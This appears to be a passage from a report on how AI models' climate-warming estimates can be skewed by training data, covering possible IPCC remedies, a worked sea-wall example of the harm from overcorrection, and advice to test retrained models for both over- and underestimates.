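Buck and colleagues describe several ways the IPCC could take a more active part, and say it has adopted none of them. It could prepare a curated collection of its main statements, figures and confidence terms for AI developers to train on. It could also create an official chatbot, license tools that others build on its reports, or partner with AI companies. A comprehensive AI policy would need its member governments to agree by consensus, which could be hard to achieve. If the IPCC does nothing, other groups may use AI to write "shadow" assessments from the same literature, and readers could pick whichever one suits them.

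A curated collection would help most directly with the problems described here, if it kept each finding with its scenario. It should draw on the chapters and Technical Summaries as well as the Summaries for Policymakers, which Galiani and colleagues found somewhat more severe. The collection would still contain no scenario likelihoods, but a developer could train the model to give several published estimates and name their sources, such as Rhodium's median of 2.8 °C and Pielke's of 2.1 °C. Users could then see some of the dispute, which is better than having a company or a government settle it out of sight.

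### How a correction can go too far

Most of these remedies lower the probability that a model assigns to severe outcomes, and they can lower it too far. For example, a hypothetical port could spend $10 million on a higher sea wall that would prevent $400 million of damage if warming exceeds 4 °C. On average, the wall pays for itself if the chance of such warming is above 10 ÷ 400 = 2.5%, so a port relying on a model that wrongly puts the chance below 2.5% could reject a worthwhile wall.

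| Model's estimate of the chance | Expected damage without the wall | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (skewed) | $160 million | Build |
| 5% (taken as correct) | $20 million | Build |
| 1% (overcorrected) | $4 million | Do not build |

The skewed estimate is much further from the truth than the overcorrected one, but it leads to the right decision here. The overcorrected estimate is only four points too low, yet it leaves the port unprotected. This doesn't justify leaving the skew alone, because the skewed estimate would be the harmful one for a wall costing $50 million. But small errors near zero deserve as much attention as large errors at higher probabilities.

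New training data could overcorrect the skew by leading a model to confuse emissions with temperature. If thousands of added documents describe the RCP8.5 emissions scenario as implausible, the model may come to treat 4 °C of warming as implausible too. People have already made this mistake, as when a Fox News host announced that the United Nations had withdrawn all its dire predictions. Post-training could add to the problem if graders mark down any mention of a severe outcome as alarmism. The appendix's advice to emphasise what scientists can already measure could also add to it, because nobody can yet measure the damage from future warming.

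The correction might also spread to other subjects. A model trained to discount frightening climate projections could start to underestimate the risk of pandemics or dam failures. In a similar case, training on reactions to everyday events changed how readily models said "I don't know" to factual questions. Some models may also need no downward correction. In the ice-sheet study by Lorenz and Fritz, both models' estimates for 2050 were already about half those of the human experts.

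Developers should measure a model's estimates before changing its training data, then test the retrained model for both overestimates and underestimates. A corrected model should still give 4.4 °C as the central estimate for SSP5-8.5, and 2.6 to 4.4 °C as the range for the new High scenario. It should give a low but nonzero chance of exceeding 4 °C, and still describe how that much warming would affect crops, coasts and cities. If its estimates fall below the range of published projections, or if it discusses unlikely disasters in other fields less readily than before, the developer has added too much corrective text.
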